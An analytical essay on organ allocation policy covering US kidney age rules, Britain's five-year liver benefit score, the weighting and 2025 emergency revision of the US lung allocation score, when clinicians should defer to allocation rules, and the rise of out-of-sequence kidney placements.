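One exception in the Act lets a programme use age to approximate something it needs to know for its normal operation but cannot practically measure directly. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) describes how officials applied this test. They thought the 15-year limit was arbitrary, because a patient 16 years younger than the donor is not very different medically from one who is 14 years younger. But they accepted age as one part of a survival estimate, since it could stand in for conditions such as heart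 disease that were missing from the network's data.

Eidelson finds this distinction puzzling. A cut-off on a survival score will also exclude some people who would have qualified if they had been a year younger. Both plans take age into account because it predicts how long people will live. Officials may have been deferring to whatever looked medical.

Eidelson also suggests a better defence, that the two rules have different public meanings. Openly sorting patients by age could suggest that older people are worth less, even if the network only meant to count the years they had left. When the US Environmental Protection Agency put a lower value on saving people over 70, protesters wore price tags that read "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off". A score that combines age with diabetes and time on dialysis may be less insulting, but an older patient who misses out on a kidney because of it loses just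 as much.

### The 2014 compromise

The system that OPTN adopted in 2014 gives the fifth of adults expected to live longest after a transplant priority for the fifth of kidneys expected to last longest. It estimates patients' survival from their age, time on dialysis, diabetes status and any previous transplant. For other kidneys, it does not match by expected survival and ranks patients mainly by waiting time, now counted from the start of dialysis. OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) records that only 121 of 225 public responses favoured the plan.

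Two invented patients show how far it retreated from LYFT. Nora is 35, has spent two years on dialysis and would gain 12 years from a transplant. Omar is 60, has spent seven years on dialysis and would gain four. Only Nora is in the top fifth for estimated survival. Both get points only for waiting. For simplicity, each would gain the same number of years from any kidney.

| Kidney (0 is best, 1 is worst) | Nora's 2008 score | Omar's 2008 score | First under the 2008 plan | First under the 2014 system |
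|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 4.8 | Nora | Nora |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 5.6 | Nora | Omar |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 6.5 | Omar | Omar |

Nora would have come first for roughly the best half of all kidneys under the 2008 plan, but she comes first only for the best fifth under the compromise.

The compromise also changed what the network predicted. LYFT measured how much longer a patient would live because of the transplant, but the 2014 score estimates only how long the patient would live after it. In 2008 the committee had rejected a system based on that estimate, partly because the estimate ignored how soon some patients would die on dialysis. The committee gave the example of people with type 1 diabetes, who often do badly on dialysis and very well with a transplant. Under the 2014 formula, a 30-year-old with diabetes scores about the same as a 53-year-old without it if both have been on dialysis for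 two years.

*Fixing a Mismatch* (Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example. A 27-year-old with type 1 diabetes, two failed transplants and eight years on dialysis has the same estimated survival as a 64-year-old who has never needed dialysis or had a transplant. Both fall outside the top fifth for estimated survival, so the 64-year-old could get a young donor's kidney before the 27-year-old after enough time on the list. The paper proposes that the network match donors and patients by age, much as the committee proposed in 2011.

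The estimates are also rough. Given two random recipients, the score correctly predicts which will live longer about 69% of the time. Using every available factor would raise this only to about 71%, so the committee lost little accuracy by keeping the formula simple. It argued that the score was good enough to divide patients into two broad groups, but not to rank them individually.

OPTN forecast that the compromise would add 8,380 years of life annually, compared with 3,402 for the 2008 plan. The two forecasts may count different things, so they don't show that the compromise was better. In the 2008 simulation, recipients lived 10,268 more years after their transplants, but the gain was only 3,402 after subtracting the years they could have expected to live without a transplant. The network has since been working on a points-based replacement for the 2014 system, and OPTN (2025) reported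 that it was modelling how different priorities would affect patients.

### A liver score that stops at five years

Until 2018, Britain offered livers within regions to the patients with the most severe disease. It then moved to a national list and a new score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims of the change as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

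Each time a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every patient who might receive it. The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient. As Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain, the score is also a subtraction:

benefit score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

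But the calculation counts only the next five years. Suppose Ruth, who is 28, would live three years without a transplant and 35 with one. Sam, who is 62, would live one year without a transplant and 14 with one. Over their whole lives, Ruth would gain 32 years and Sam 13. Over five years, Ruth would gain two years (5 − 3) and Sam four (5 − 1), so Sam gets the liver.

| Years counted | Ruth's gain | Sam's gain | Who comes first |
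|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Sam |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | Sam |
| 20 | 17 | 13 | Ruth |
| Whole life | 32 | 13 | Ruth |

Doubling the period to ten years wouldn't put Ruth ahead of Sam. She ranks higher only when the calculation covers more than 16 years, because most of her advantage comes after his death.

The real score uses averages, and about 85% of recipients survive for five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. Because that figure varies so little, patients' ranking depends mainly on the number subtracted from it, their predicted survival without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without a liver. The health service introduced the score to prioritise benefit, but the resulting order was close to sickest first.

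The American kidney committee had anticipated this problem. It tested periods from 10 to 30 years and found that shorter ones favoured patients who would do badly on the waiting list, while longer ones favoured those with more life ahead of them after a transplant. It decided against limiting the years counted because kidney recipients live a long time. The British designers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. In 2015 a patient group told officials that the limit would understate the benefit to younger adults, but the officials kept it.

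### The critics and the health service's reply

The issue became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. She had found out about the score by accident. Her doctors knew little about it, and health officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She learned that her doctors couldn't override the score and that she couldn't appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could never score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

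NHS Blood and Transplant said a similar claim about people under 40 was wrong. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that young adults could get a liver through the score, but not that their chances were fair. To judge that, we would need to know how many were waiting, how ill they were and how many died, compared with older patients.

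Some of the results were good. Short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after the new scheme began, and death rates became more equal across age groups, even as livers moved from younger patients to older ones. Someone who thinks every patient should face the same risk of dying on the list could see the more equal death rates as an improvement, but achieving them wasn't one of the service's announced aims.

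An earlier paper in The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), argued for algorithms that patients and clinicians can understand. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the implausible output was that the model predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Cancer therefore lowered a patient's score, and patients with cancer rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years.

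The designers had used separate models, built from different data sources, for patients with and without cancer. Each could look sensible by itself, and the problem appeared only when somebody entered the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without.

People could see that this was a fault without settling a moral dispute, since no one had proposed that cancer patients should wait longer for having cancer. A reader commenting on Narayanan and colleagues' essay points to a partial defence in The Lancet, that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and that the cancer can return after an early transplant. Those reasons could justify a lower priority for some of these patients, but they wouldn't show that having cancer improves survival.

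NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital. Narayanan and colleagues say the 2022 revision corrected the bias against cancer patients but left the five-year limit in place.

The policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the national scheme and its benefit score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, written shortly before 2026, reports that a committee had finished reviewing the scheme and was moving to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe appears to be the Rowe who co-wrote the Lancet critique.

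### Moral choices inside the models

Similar problems occur beyond these two schemes. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale et al., 2024) reviewed 127 articles on US organ allocation and found that the design of many scores didn't match their stated ethical aims.

Their clearest example is the index that OPTN uses to grade kidneys. It originally treated a kidney from a Black donor as about 20% more likely to fail than an otherwise identical kidney, although nobody had found a biological cause that applied to Black donors in general. In one study, replacing race with a test for variants of the APOL1 gene moved about 85% of Black donors' kidneys into a lower-risk category. In another, researchers removed race, and the index's accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.639 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Race therefore added almost nothing to the predictions, but including it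 made these kidneys look worse and hospitals more likely to discard them. When Giorgakis and colleagues listed the index's factors in 2025, race was no longer among them.

Dale and colleagues are less convincing about livers. They suggest that giving women 1.33 extra points in the latest version of MELD, the American urgency score for livers, conflicts with the score's purpose as an objective measure of disease. But the score uses blood levels of creatinine, which tend to be lower in people with less muscle, so earlier versions could make women look healthier than they were. If they did, the extra points make the score a better measure of urgency. Dale and colleagues are right, however, to ask for evidence that earlier versions were less accurate for women.

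They recommend separating prediction from allocation. Statisticians would estimate survival as accurately as they could, and policymakers would then decide openly how much those estimates should count. This would make it easier to see when someone had adjusted a prediction for the sake of fairness. This separation wouldn't have been enough to protect Ruth, because a model can predict five-year survival perfectly and still leave out most of what she would gain. Narayanan and colleagues point out that people usually check which facts go into a formula, although what it predicts often matters more. Removing age from the British score, for example, would not change the five-year limit.

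A board can find choices like this by changing them and seeing which patients move up or down the list, as the American committee did with the number of years. It would still have to decide which result it wanted. Someone who believes in greatest benefit should want the longest period that the data can support, and might accept a rough forecast over 20 years instead of a good one over five. Someone who thinks Sam's claim is as strong as Ruth's could defend the five-year limit in public, but the British designers chose it because of the data they had.

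Better data might therefore satisfy Ruth, who complains that the score doesn't measure the benefit it was supposed to, but not Omar, who could still object that Nora's extra years shouldn't put her ahead of someone who had waited five years longer.

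## Who had the last word on the US lung allocation score?

Lungs were the first organ for which the United States combined every consideration into a single score. The country consulted patients and the public in 2020 on how much each consideration should count, and the score took effect in March 2023. In November 2025 the board of OPTN, the national transplant network, voted at a two-hour meeting to change the weights, against the advice of its own lung committee. The weights affect everyone on the waiting list for lungs, which 3,710 people joined in 2024, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*.

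### Circles on a map

From 2005 the network ranked lung patients by the lung allocation score. It started from how many days of the next year a patient could expect to live with new lungs and without them:

days with a transplant − 2 × days without one

Someone who could expect to live 330 days with a transplant and 100 without one got 330 − 200 = 130. Someone who could expect 350 days with a transplant and 300 without one got 350 − 600 = −250. The network then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100. Because the days without a transplant counted double, the score gave more weight to urgency than to survival after the transplant.

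But under rules adopted in 2017, distance took priority over the score. Lungs went to patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor before anyone further away, so a very ill patient with a score of 90 at 251 nautical miles ranked below a patient with a score of 30 within the limit.

Nobody had decided how many points a mile was worth, so Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, worked it out from the rankings. Economists use revealed preference analysis to infer what people value from what they choose. Here the chooser was a computer program following the network's rules. The researchers took 6,466 ranked lists for adult donors from 2018 and looked for the formula that best reproduced the order. Leaving out a term for young children, it was

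points = 0.040 × lung allocation score − 0.007 × distance ± 1.008 for blood type,

where patients gained 1.008 if their blood type was identical to the donor's and lost it if not. On this formula, 25 points of medical priority were worth about 143 miles. A patient with a score of 50 at 200 miles gets 1.608 points, and one with a score of 90 at 251 miles gets 2.851. The formula puts the sicker patient first, while the circles did the opposite.

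The analysis gave distance 81% of the total weight, but this figure is somewhat misleading because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 miles away. Over the first 500 miles, distance changes a patient's points by 3.5, slightly less than the 3.8 that separates the highest and lowest medical priority.

### Turning comparisons into weights

To work out the weights, the network used the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. People compare considerations two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is extremely important compared with the other). Suppose Priya rates urgency over survival at 2, urgency over distance at 6 and survival over distance at 5.

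| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.58 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| Distance | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Each comparison also appears in reverse, so survival over urgency is 1/2. To get the weights, we multiply the three numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide it by the sum of the three cube roots, 3.97.

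Priya's answers are slightly inconsistent. She said urgency matters twice as much as survival, and survival five times as much as distance. Urgency should then matter ten times as much as distance, but she said six. The method's compromise is about seven.

This is easier than asking people for exact weights, which the kidney interviewees couldn't give. But it treats words as ratios. In the network's version, a 5 meant a "strong" preference, and someone who strongly prefers urgency to distance may not think it matters five times as much. Participants also compare urgency and survival in general, without being told how much of each is at stake. One participant objected that urgency and survival shouldn't be alternatives, because what matters is the difference a transplant makes.

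### Who took part in 2020, and what they wanted

According to Alcorn's *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2020), 196 people took part in the exercise, which ran from August to early October 2020. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of participants and patients 31%. Most of the "patients" were transplant recipients or their relatives, so few can have been waiting for lungs. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on about 16 comparisons, or about half a minute per comparison.

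The table compares their weights with those of OPTN's lung committee and those in the policy that followed. "Hard to match" covers blood type, height, and antibodies that would attack many donors' lungs. "Placement efficiency" mostly means being close to the donor.

| Consideration | Lung committee, 2020 (%) | Participants, 2020 (%) | In force from March 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 27 | 18 | 25 |
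| Survival after transplant | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| Hard to match | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Under 18 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| Past living donor | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The committee's published figures add up to only 91%. Alcorn says the committee gave 54% to equity, but the three equity items (hard to match, under 18 and past donor) add up to 45%. The missing nine points therefore probably belong to one of those three, most likely "hard to match", which ranked third, ahead of survival.

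The participants' column weights six groups equally so that the hospital professionals don't dominate it. The groups disagreed most about urgency, which only the hospital professionals ranked first. Staff of organ procurement organisations ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. These staff, whose job includes placing organs, also cared more about placement efficiency than any other group did.

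When asked to divide 100% between urgency and survival, the American public gave survival 64% and hospital professionals gave it 44%. Every group wanted survival to count for more than the 33% it had under the old score. In Switzerland, the public preferred to treat the sickest first, while GPs leaned towards prognosis. The American exercise attracted volunteers who were already interested in transplants, so it can't show that the two countries differ, but it is a reason not to assume that the public always favours rescue.

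Several participants wanted placement efficiency to count least, and one wrote that the priority should be the patient, not what was easy for procurement staff. Others foresaw the trouble that came later. One warned that "the longer the allocation process takes, the more viable organs are buried", and people at the regional meetings worried that the new system would make allocation slower and more complicated.

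### Choosing among six versions

The committee still had to decide how to balance urgency, survival and placement efficiency. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues simulated six versions of the score on patients on the list in 2018 and 2019 (*Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, 2022). Under the old circle-based rules, 435 of the simulated patients died waiting. The table shows the deaths under each version of the score.

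| Weight on placement efficiency | Urgency and survival count equally | Urgency counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

All six versions did far better than the circles, mostly because very sick patients could get lungs from further away. Survival after transplant was about the same in all six for the two years the simulation covered. Children, short patients and people with blood type O got transplants faster. Patients aged 65 or over did worse, and their share of transplants fell from 36% to between 30% and 33%. Transplant rates also fell for Black candidates in most versions.

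The policy that took effect in 2023 matches the version with 260 deaths. Doubling the weight of urgency would have meant 29 fewer deaths. The network accepted those 29 deaths, at least in simulation, so that lungs would go more often to people expected to live a long time with them. This is a defensible moral choice, and Valapour and colleagues say openly that the key features of allocation are values rather than clinical facts.

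The consultation informed this policy but did not determine it. The new score gives survival more weight than either the committee or the participants had given it, and gives past living donors less. It also counts five years of survival instead of one, as several commenters had urged.

### Early results, and a narrower exercise for kidneys

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list after the change, but that patients with blood type O or many antibodies still had worse access. In October 2025 the lung committee was still looking for ways to get those patients transplants sooner (OPTN, 2025). The simulations had predicted the overall direction correctly, but they had also predicted a large gain for type O.

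In 2022 OPTN ran a similar exercise for kidneys. It drew 431 people, more than twice as many, but they were less varied. Hospital professionals made up 65%, patients 10%, and the general public or others 1%. OPTN reported the results both with each person counting equally and with each group counting equally, and both methods have problems. Counting people equally gives professionals more than six times as much say as patients. If groups count equally and "general public or other" is one of them, its four or so members have as much say as about 280 professionals. Publishing both at least lets readers see which results depend on the weighting.

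Kidneys still have no score of this kind. By November 2025 OPTN had paused work on similar scores for other organs. Summaries of its February 2026 executive committee meeting and its May and June board meetings mention no restart, so the 2014 kidney system remains in place.

### Five weeks in 2025

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported in October 2025 that out-of-sequence allocation had risen since the new lung score began. About 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. HRSA thought the score might be part of the cause.

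HRSA's reasons were practical. Without the circles, the patients at the top of a list are spread over more hospitals. OPTN (2025) reports that the median number of lung programmes among the first 25 places rose from roughly 8 to 15. The first hospital gets an hour to answer and each later patient adds half an hour, so reaching the twentieth patient can take about 11 hours. Staff with a donor family waiting may skip to a hospital that usually accepts. HRSA also pointed out that compliance fell in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation a lot, but not in the West, where it had changed little. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, though other differences between the regions could explain it.

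On 16 October the board asked the lung committee to consider changes. Two weeks later the committee said it opposed any change expected to increase deaths on the waiting list. It wanted the network to find out which procurement organisations skipped patients most and why, since a few accounted for most cases. It also wanted to speed up tools the board had already approved, such as filters that remove offers a hospital would never accept. Some of these tools were waiting for approval from another federal office.

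Committee members also doubted HRSA's explanation. Most skipping happened near the top of the list, before staff had contacted many hospitals. HRSA's representatives answered that staff might have learned to expect a long process and stopped trying. That is possible, but it makes HRSA's explanation harder to test. Out-of-sequence allocation had also begun to fall without any change to the score.

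On 13 November the committee learned that the board wanted a proposal within a week. Four days later it considered three ways of giving more weight to placement efficiency, and all 12 members who voted preferred to change nothing while they watched the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted. Nine chose raising the weight from 10% to 15% with a new distance scale, and three abstained (OPTN, 2025).

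The board did insist, voting 30 to 2 on 20 November to raise the weight to 15% as an emergency measure, which allowed it to act before asking for public comment. OPTN (2025) records that the committee's chair had reported that members were unanimously uncomfortable, and that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs was already approaching its pre-2023 level.

### Where the five points came from

The board took the five points from every other category by multiplying each weight by 85/90, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Urgency and survival each fell from 25 to about 23.6, priority for children from 20 to 18.9, and the three hard-to-match categories (height, antibodies and blood type) together from 15 to 14.2. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026) repeats a common error when it says that the board took the points from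 categories such as these three, which together supplied less than one of the five.

The other considerations therefore keep the same weights relative to one another, and only their exchange rate with distance has changed. Suppose Tara's hospital is near the donor and earns full marks for distance, while Vera's is further away and earns half. Vera is 6 points ahead on everything else. Under the 2023 weights distance gives Tara back 5 points, so Vera gets the lungs. Under the new weights Vera's lead shrinks to about 5.7 and Tara's advantage from distance grows to 7.5, so Tara gets them. (This leaves out the new distance scale, which reduces the marks of distant hospitals more steeply.)

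The critics are still right to worry about hard-to-match patients. If Vera is very short, few donors have lungs that fit her, so she needs access to distant ones too. A representative of the national transplant registry told the committee that short patients, who are more often women, already had worse access, and that the disadvantages of being short and having blood type O compound each other.

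The simulations suggest a small number of additional deaths, but the exact number is uncertain. In the 2022 study, moving from 10% to 15% raised deaths over two years from 260 to 269, though that version took the five percentage points only from urgency and survival. In the committee's own simulation, the option the board adopted increased deaths slightly, by less than the margin of error.

The expected benefit was small too. In the same simulation, the median number of hospitals in the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14, and lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less. If staff skipped patients because the number of hospitals had risen from 8 to 15, a fall of two would reverse only part of that rise. OPTN itself says the change won't eliminate out-of-sequence allocation.

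### The public answers afterwards

The new weights took effect in May 2026, and HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* describes them as a way to shorten travel, simplify allocation and improve compliance. Public comment ran from 20 May to 3 July, according to OPTN (2026).

Most of the published comments that mention the board's vote oppose it. Many are copies of one letter, which the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) invited people to personalise and submit. The letter objects that the board gave no evidence of an emergency, ignored its experts without a clinical reason, and planned to catch problems afterwards instead of modelling them first. The foundation counted nearly 350 people who had used the letter. Their copies show that many people care, but add no new arguments. The foundation also reported that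 the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation opposed the change.

In their comments, directors of lung programmes in California and Washington argued that giving geography more weight conflicts with the Final Rule. That isn't clear-cut, since the rule also requires organs to be placed efficiently. Even Infinite Legacy, a procurement organisation that might benefit from an easier list, said that efficiency points shouldn't come at the expense of medical urgency, though it supported the aim of reducing out-of-sequence allocation.

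Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution, first criticised the change and then partly defended it. In a comment of 5 June, Sinha argued that the old weights may have encouraged hospitals to wait until patients were extremely ill, because those patients earned so many points. Giving distance more weight could weaken that incentive, and patients might then get transplants earlier and live longer overall. The board acted on a different argument, and nobody had modelled Sinha's.

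The process had other faults. At a board meeting on 5 June, a member complained that no new comments had appeared online since 22 May. OPTN (2026) attributes this to a website pagination error that hid newer comments. Another member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, so that people could judge the lung change, but learned that the figures weren't ready.

The emergency weights were in force when comments closed. They expire after 12 months, in May 2027, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them.

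### What the two sides disagreed about

Much of the dispute was factual. HRSA wanted the change because it expected staff to skip fewer patients, and would presumably lose interest if they didn't. The committee feared more deaths and worse access for short patients and children, and would have had much less to object to if it had been sure neither would happen. A member asked whether being skipped makes a patient more likely to die. This is probably the most important fact in the argument, but the meeting summary doesn't include an answer.

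Even better figures wouldn't have settled how many extra deaths, if any, a more reliable queue is worth. The committee said it would oppose any change to the score that was expected to raise deaths on the list, but adopting the 2023 score had already meant accepting 29 extra simulated deaths in return for longer survival. Its position makes sense if it was willing to accept more deaths for that but not for a more orderly list. HRSA's representatives valued order more highly, saying that allocation should be rational rather than arbitrary and that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. They have a point, since a carefully weighted score doesn't help a patient whom staff skip.

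The procedural complaint is the strongest of the three. Judged by Daniels and Sabin's conditions of publicity, relevance, appeals and enforcement, the network did fairly well at being open about what happened. The board met in public, and OPTN published the votes and the committee's objections. It did worse at giving reasons. The summary of the November meeting records only that members discussed urgency, whether the improvement would outlast the extra scrutiny, and the effect on the paused work for other organs. The worry about scrutiny is a good answer to the committee's best argument, because staff may follow the list only while they are being watched. But the board never explained publicly whether this was why it overruled the committee. LifeLink of Georgia, another procurement organisation, accepted in its OPTN comment that the board had the authority to decide, but asked it to explain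 why it departed from the committee's advice.

The consideration about other organs is more troubling. Lung patients could accept that a shorter list might save lungs, but they have less reason to accept lower priority so that the network can resume work on kidneys.

The claim of an emergency also looks weaker now, because the new weights took effect 24 weeks after the board voted in November. The public comment period lasted just over six weeks, so the network could have held it before the change and still introduced the weights on the same day. It could also have used the time for more modelling. In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) was already asking whether the network was using the emergency procedure and what that meant for public comment.

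It is also unclear who could hear an appeal. HRSA oversees the network and would normally check that it had followed a fair process, but the agency had also pressed for the change. Its representative told the committee in October that HRSA wouldn't dictate a policy, and OPTN (2026) later described the board's vote as a response to an HRSA directive. The board formally made the final decision, but it answered to the agency that had raised the problem.

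The expiry date gives critics a second chance, but some of the evidence may come too late. HRSA told the committee that two months would be enough to see whether compliance had improved. The registry's representative said that deaths on the list are so rare that a real increase would take much longer to detect. By May 2027 the board could know whether staff are skipping fewer patients, but not whether more patients have died. The compliance figures will also be hard to interpret, because skipping was already falling before the weights changed.

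## When should a clinician follow an allocation policy they think is wrong?

Lung specialists who opposed the board's new weights have had to work under them since May 2026. Clinicians who treat other organs face the same problem whenever they think a ranking puts the wrong patient first.

Suppose Dr Haddad is treating Paul, whose disease has stiffened his heart. Paul is in the fourth of the six levels in the US ranking of adult heart patients, and the pumps that would move him up are poorly suited to stiff hearts. Haddad thinks Paul has a 20% chance of dying within six weeks without a transplant. Rosa, a patient at another hospital, ranks above Paul in the second level, but her chance is 12%. Haddad could accept the ranking, openly ask for an exception, or give Paul a pump he doesn't need so that he qualifies for a higher level.

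### Reasons to defer

The law is one reason to accept the ranking. The Final Rule requires staff to offer organs according to the network's policies, even if they disagree with them. But people can have a legal duty to follow a bad rule, so Haddad may want a further reason.

If Haddad may depart from the ranking whenever he thinks it is wrong, so may every other surgeon, and a patient's chances will depend on which surgeon they have. Patients also need to be able to predict how the list works, for example to decide whether to accept an imperfect kidney now or wait for a better one. A shared rule also protects them from favouritism. Haddad sees Paul every day and has never met Rosa, so he could favour Paul without realising it.

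The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued more generally in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by judging for yourself. The directive then replaces your own weighing of those reasons. The board already considered urgency when it designed the six levels, so Haddad would count urgency twice if he weighed it alongside the ranking.

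This can justify deferring even to an authority that makes mistakes. Suppose that in choices between two patients the ranking picks the one with the stronger claim 80% of the time, that Haddad would do so 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in

(0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.38

of cases, and the ranking will be right in 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, of those. Haddad does better by deferring, although he is right in more than a third of their disagreements.

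But if Haddad's judgments about patients with stiff hearts are better than the ranking, Raz's argument gives him no reason to defer to it about them. The percentages also depend on our being able to find out who was right. We can learn from records which patients died soonest, but not whether urgency should outweigh years of life gained, which also makes moral experts hard to identify. On moral questions, the stronger argument for deferring is that people need to coordinate, because two hospitals can't each apply their own theory to the same heart. Raz also counts the need to coordinate as a basis for authority.

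### Limits

Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If a long list of numbers contains exactly one fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. An error of several thousand may go unnoticed until someone redoes the sum. A clinician can recognise a clear mistake without redoing the authority's work. The British liver score contained a clear mistake, since it predicted that cancer would lengthen a patient's life. If the new lung weights are wrong, the mistake is not a clear one, because a surgeon would have to redo the whole balance between urgency, survival and distance to find it.

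A rule can also fail in cases its writers didn't foresee. The six levels are supposed to identify the patients in most danger, and if Haddad is right, they don't do that for Paul. Haddad can object without rejecting the policy's aim.

Clinicians have a stronger reason to resist a policy that discriminates, because nobody has much obligation to obey a rule that treats some patients as less than equal. Even then, they can often resist honestly. For example, a doctor who distrusted the old race-based kidney equation could measure a Black patient's kidney function directly and report the result.

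Doctors also have a duty to their own patients. Haddad should argue for Paul, and tell him if another hospital might serve him better. But just as a lawyer may not forge evidence for a client, Haddad may not mislead the people who decide between Paul and Rosa.

### Kidneys out of sequence

American kidney allocation shows what can happen when organisations often act on their own judgement. About one in 45 transplanted organs of all kinds were allocated out of sequence in 2018 and nearly one in five in 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,595 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024, up from 328 in 2020. The 2024 figure was 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. Procurement organisations also began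 skipping much earlier in the ranking, at a median position of 466 in 2020 and 29 in 2024.

Defenders say this saves kidneys. A kidney deteriorates while staff work down the list, so if hospitals keep refusing one from an older donor, it may be best to call a surgeon known to use such kidneys. Giorgakis and colleagues think the practice makes moral sense when staff use it properly. They say most surgeons would rather transplant an older kidney locally than lose hours while distant hospitals turn it down. Procurement organisations also have a strong incentive to place organs, because regulators grade them partly on how many of their organs get transplanted and, KSAT reports, may close some that do badly.

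Yu and colleagues tested the rescue argument on 4,313 donors who each had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same donor are usually of similar quality, and the first typically went to the patient in ninth place. In 2024, staff began skipping patients for the second kidney at a median position of 28. Only 14.8% of the second kidneys that year went to the hospital that had accepted the first, although that hospital had just shown it would use the donor's organs.

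| Median or share, 2020–2024 | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the kidney spent in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Distance travelled (nautical miles) | 122 | 164 |
| Recipient's years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |

Patients and kidneys survived about equally well in both groups. Most of these second kidneys don't seem to have been rescued from being discarded, but the evidence has limits. Pairs like these supplied only 37% of the out-of-sequence kidneys in 2024. In 52% of cases, staff placed both of a donor's kidneys out of sequence, and those kidneys may have been harder to place. The registry doesn't record damage to a single kidney, and 58% of the second kidneys were right kidneys, which surgeons often like less because the vein is shorter. Every kidney in the study was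 transplanted, so the study can't show how many would otherwise have been discarded.

Trends in unused kidneys offer little support for the rescue argument. From 2020 to 2023, out-of-sequence transplants rose almost ninefold while the proportion of discarded kidneys rose by 6.8%, according to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Health Equity*. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative, an advocacy group, says the discard rate fell in 2025, when skipping also fell. If skipping had rescued many kidneys, we might expect discards to move in the opposite direction from skipping, but the mix of donors changed too.

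The main objection is that skipping replaces a public rule with private judgement. Jesse Schold, one of the researchers, told CU Anschutz that it lets staff choose the patients they think best without any transparent policy, which leaves room for bias. Yu said in an interview, *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026), that some procurement organisations and hospitals deal with each other often, even when they are far apart. Dialysis Patient Citizens (2025), a patients' group, warned of favouritism and side payments, and wanted staff to depart from the list only in actual emergencies. None of this proves corruption, but a skipped hospital may never learn that a kidney was available, so its patients can't tell whether staff skipped it to keep the kidney from going to waste or to favour someone else.

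### What regulators did

In February 2025, HRSA (2025) told the network that procurement organisations had no legal authority to skip patients to avoid waste. The Final Rule's exception covers only a transplant hospital that has received a particular organ and finds that the intended patient can't use it. HRSA also told the network to ban batched offers, because the law requires offers to individual patients. It noted that some staff seemed to be making offers by text message, where nobody could audit the offers.

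In a second directive in May, HRSA (2025) ordered a public dashboard and warnings to the organisations that skipped patients most. It also asked for closer review when a hospital complained that staff had skipped its patient. The dashboard opened in August (*HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, Becker's Hospital Review).

By November 2025, skipping had declined significantly nationwide across all organs, according to HRSA figures reported by OPTN (2025). In its May directive, HRSA had already welcomed early signs of better compliance, which it took to mean that staff respond to education about the existing rules. If HRSA was right, staff could have avoided some of the earlier skipping.

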